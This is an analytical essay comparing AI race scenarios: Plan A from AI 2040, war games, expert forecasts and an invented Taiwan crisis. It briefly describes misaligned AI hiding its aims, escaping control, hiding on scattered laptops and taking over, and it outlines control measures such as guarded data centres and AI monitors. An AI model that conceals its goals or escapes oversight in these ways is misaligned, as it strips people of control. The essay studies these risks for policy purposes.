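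| Rival superintelligences | The United States and China, roughly level | Too little to be sure who would win | A misjudgement early in the race | Fear of retaliation | An uneasy peace or a catastrophic war |
| A single superintelligence | One state or company | Possibly nothing until it is too late | Fear that the gap will soon be too wide to close | Checks and balances inside the winner | A rival's first strike, or lasting tyranny |
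| Rogue superintelligence | A developer that cut corners | Very little, because the AI hides its aims | The AI escapes control | None that is reliable by then | Humanity loses power or dies out |
| RAND's eight futures | Anyone from one central project to many scattered ones | Varies | Varies | Varies | From American or Chinese advantage to war or rule by AGI |

In Plan A, the safeguards start working years before anyone has a superintelligence. In most of the other scenarios in the table, people turn to safeguards when the dangerous system already exists or is very close. The scenarios do differ in this way, but Plan A assumes the early start.

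The Ottawa participants who discussed an American monopoly on superintelligence saw nuclear war as the main risk, because a rival might strike before the United States got too far ahead. They also argued that a rival might attack because it wrongly believed a superintelligence existed. Those who discussed a Chinese monopoly were more pessimistic. Some called it the worst thing that could happen, and nobody identified a benefit. Several explained the difference by pointing out that the United States was Canada's ally. A workshop in Beijing would probably have reversed these judgments, so how bad dominance looks depends partly on who is asked.

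Cass-Beggs and da Mota built their scenarios from three variables: how capable AI becomes, whether people can control it, and how many actors are at the frontier. Of the 30 combinations, they deliberately picked some of the more extreme. They doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence by 2030, but included controllable ones because some companies and governments are hoping for them. They recommend international cooperation against the worst risks, but whether states cooperate is not one of their variables, so the workshop gives reasons to want cooperation without testing whether it works.

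### Plan A, from 2029 to 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* tells the story of Plan A year by year. The group, which also published *AI 2027*, stresses that it is recommending this course and not predicting it. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The story has four stages:

- **2029:** The United States and China agree to stop AI from automating its own improvement at full speed. They halt development for about six months while they install monitoring equipment. Chips then go to data centres that both sides can inspect, and companies publish how they train their models.
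- **Early 2030s:** Development resumes at a cautious pace. Both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI's abilities at the same time, and other countries join the arrangement.
- **2035:** They pause again when AI matches the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.
- **2040:** Researchers are confident that they have solved alignment, so development restarts and superintelligence soon follows.

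In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, gives three reasons why its pause isn't longer: treaties tend to collapse, someone may have hidden chips, and better technology will eventually let small groups train dangerous systems. He therefore thinks the parties should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

The pause stops AI from becoming more capable, but the economy keeps growing. In the scenario, output roughly doubles every year, so one country could still become dominant by outgrowing the other. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. The plan therefore needs to limit economic growth as well as AI.

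The plan also has to address what happens if the deal collapses, because America and China would by then have 10 or even 100 times the computing power they started with. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained its answer in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country would make its post-deal chips easy for the other to destroy. For example, America might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's chips without bombing its territory. The group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

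### What the good ending depends on

Plan A requires the American government to behave remarkably well. Astral Codex Ten admits that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their own interests. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what its authors recommend. Its authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%.

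China also has to want the deal. Kokotajlo thinks its leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side, and he wouldn't expect them to sign while both are true. Plan A offers them America's research methods, while America keeps its lead in computing power. The group also wrote shorter stories in which talks fail because Washington won't let China check American compliance, and then the countries race or America sabotages Chinese AI. Washington's refusal is a plausible reason for China to reject a deal, but the stories can't confirm it, because the group also decided how China would act.

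According to the plan's estimates, inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to become decisive. In a country with five million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 75,000, enough for many large clusters. The plan therefore depends less on finding the chips than on a secret project being too slow to matter. Publishing frontier research weakens that assumption, because the secret project could use the latest methods without having to develop them.

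The plan also requires that people can control AIs as capable as the best human experts. It relies on guarded buildings, slow network connections and AIs from other companies watching for suspicious behaviour. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that a regulator approves a dangerous system by mistake, probably in the first years of the deal. Inspections by a rival would help only if the rival's experts didn't make the same mistake.

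*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's chips but gives no procedure for making decisions together. Kokotajlo largely accepts this objection. He expects the countries to agree on transparency and then argue, bargain and threaten case by case. Rivals may behave this way, but it leaves the hardest disputes to be settled when tensions are highest.

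The other gap concerns the vulnerable data centres, which Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* could invite seizure, sabotage or hasty destruction during a false alarm. Unlike missile submarines, these data centres would serve their purpose only because they couldn't survive an attack. The objection is strong for a sudden crisis but weaker for a slow breakdown, in which both governments might rather lose some chips than resume the race with all of them.

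### What happens when people play the race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. They choose research projects and policies, sometimes in secret, and facilitators decide the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. Races tended to destabilise the game's world even before anyone built the most powerful AI. Cyberattacks could wipe out a lead. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Good endings almost always needed cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

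The findings come from the facilitators' experience of running the 43 games, not from an experiment, although 43 would be a decent number for one. The facilitators judged which actions succeeded, so if they believed that racing was dangerous, they may have made it dangerous in the games without meaning to. Players also chose whether to cooperate, so the groups that did may have been more cautious in other ways.

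Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games. Most began a few months before AI could automate AI research, with no agreement in place. They usually ended with superintelligent AI that could easily have taken over if it was misaligned, because the players had put it in charge of more and more things to beat each other. The person playing the AI decided whether it was misaligned.

In quite a few games, the United States and China suddenly agreed to shut everything down, often after an AI had escaped, when it was usually too late. Three or four games stopped in a similar odd position, with an international group controlling most of the world's chips, at least one superpower secretly breaking the agreement, and a rogue AI hiding on scattered laptops.

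About ten games began after the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But Kokotajlo recalled roughly two in which the players limited computing power without making research transparent. They learned little about alignment, a new American government abandoned the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another game, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Cooperation between the two governments prevented a war but also led to lasting domination by both.

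### Forecasts with and without an agreement

Games can't give probabilities, so some researchers have asked experts for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 people with a strong record in forecasting on how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median forecaster said 1%.

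The participants also judged how much particular policies would lower the risk. They rated a secure network for crisis communication and reviews of the safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch among the most useful. But the disagreement about the initial level of risk is probably larger than the effect of any single policy. If a communication network cut the risk by a quarter, a figure invented for illustration, the experts' estimate would fall from 5% to 3.75%, still nearly four times what the forecasters expected without the network.

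Kokotajlo gives the closest thing to a matched pair of estimates for AI risk with and without a deal. He told 80,000 Hours that AI is more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, and put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with Plan A. The two outcomes aren't quite the same, and he is judging his own plan. If the risk were 55% without the deal and 15% with it, a 10% chance of a deal would put the overall risk at 51%. Raising that chance to 20% would lower the overall risk to 47%. The deal would greatly reduce the risk, but working towards it helps only as much as the work makes the deal more likely.

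In a worked example by the same group, domestic rules account for much of the reduction in risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it, which would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. However, Gan finds that some domestic limits raise the global risk if a foreign rival keeps racing. All these numbers are judgments, and nobody has been able to check them against actual events.

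Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread. A forecaster asked to estimate the risk if Washington and Beijing had a working crisis network may picture two governments that get on well enough to build one. A lower estimate would then reflect their friendlier relations as well as the network.

### A Taiwan crisis, one safeguard at a time

The published scenarios differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show what a hotline or an inspection alone would add. The comparison below keeps one story fixed and adds safeguards one at a time. The story is invented, so the conclusions rest on reasoning rather than measurement.

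American AI is a year ahead of Chinese AI and improving fast. Chinese leaders fear that America will soon be able to settle Taiwan's future on its own terms. After a political quarrel with Taiwan's government, they start turning back ships bound for the island. Days later, a power failure shuts down a large American data centre. An AI-written intelligence summary attributes the failure to Chinese sabotage, and American forces prepare to disable a Chinese data centre in return. Chinese commanders interpret the preparations as the start of a war and want to strike American bases first.

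#### With a hotline

With a hotline, Washington can ask Beijing about the power failure. Beijing will deny causing it whether or not it did, so the denial is weak evidence. But the call might delay an attack by two days, during which engineers could find a faulty transformer. America could also use the call to explain its military movements. The hotline can therefore prevent the accident from leading to an attack, provided that someone in Beijing answers, which has often been a problem in past crises. The blockade and China's fear of falling behind would remain, because neither is the result of a misunderstanding.

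#### With inspections as well

Suppose America and China have had inspectors in each other's largest data centres for a year. If China's inspectors confirm that America isn't training anything close to a superintelligence, Chinese leaders have less reason to think this is their last chance to act, but finding that it is would confirm their fear. Inspections would calm this crisis only if they came with a limit on what America could train and America was complying with it.

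Inspections could even make the false report more believable, since a Chinese inspector who had visited the data centre the week before would be an obvious suspect. They also wouldn't resolve the dispute over who governs Taiwan. Kokotajlo says a war over Taiwan, with causes unrelated to AI, is one example of how Plan A's transparency could end. As the crisis got worse, either government might send the inspectors home, and the other would then wonder what it was hiding.

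#### With allied commitments as well

Now suppose Japan and Australia had publicly promised, well before the crisis, to help defend Taiwan. If China believed them, it would see a blockade as riskier and might never start one. This fits the modest deterrent effect that some studies find for defensive alliances. It is the only one of the three safeguards that directly affects China's decision to blockade.

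If China attacked anyway, more countries would be in the war and Chinese commanders would have more bases to worry about. A promise that took effect next year would also give China a reason to attack this year. The allies could reduce this danger by also promising not to support a formal declaration of independence by Taiwan, which would give China something to lose by attacking.

Even with all three safeguards, China might still expect to be at America's mercy in a few years. The hotline can't change that expectation, and the alliance may strengthen it. Only a limit on America's lead that China could verify would address it directly.

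### Whether cooperation is the cause

Even if researchers one day had a long record of AI rivalries and found that countries with agreements fought less, the agreements might have had no effect. In the invented example below, friendly pairs of countries have a 2% chance of war and hostile pairs a 20% chance, whether or not they sign an agreement.

| | Pairs with an agreement | Pairs without one |
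|---|---|---|
| Friendly pairs | 40 | 10 |
| Hostile pairs | 10 | 40 |
| Expected wars | 2.8 | 8.2 |

The pairs with agreements have about a third as many wars, although the agreements do nothing. Friendly countries simply sign more of them.

The opposite bias is also possible, because security arrangements can look harmful when states adopt them in response to danger. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, so a survey of states with hotlines would include some of the most dangerous rivalries in history. The AI Futures Project's war games have both biases. The Plan A games began with two governments that already wanted a deal, so their better results combine the effect of the deal with the effect of wanting it. In the other games, governments often cooperated only after an AI had escaped, which would make cooperation appear to be associated with disaster.

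Random assignment would remove much of this bias from the games. Organisers could give 40 groups the same hostile starting point and the same AI, then toss a coin to decide which groups get inspectors. People who didn't know which groups had inspectors could score the endings. The games would still measure only how players and referees behave, but whether a group had inspectors would no longer depend on how well its players already got on.
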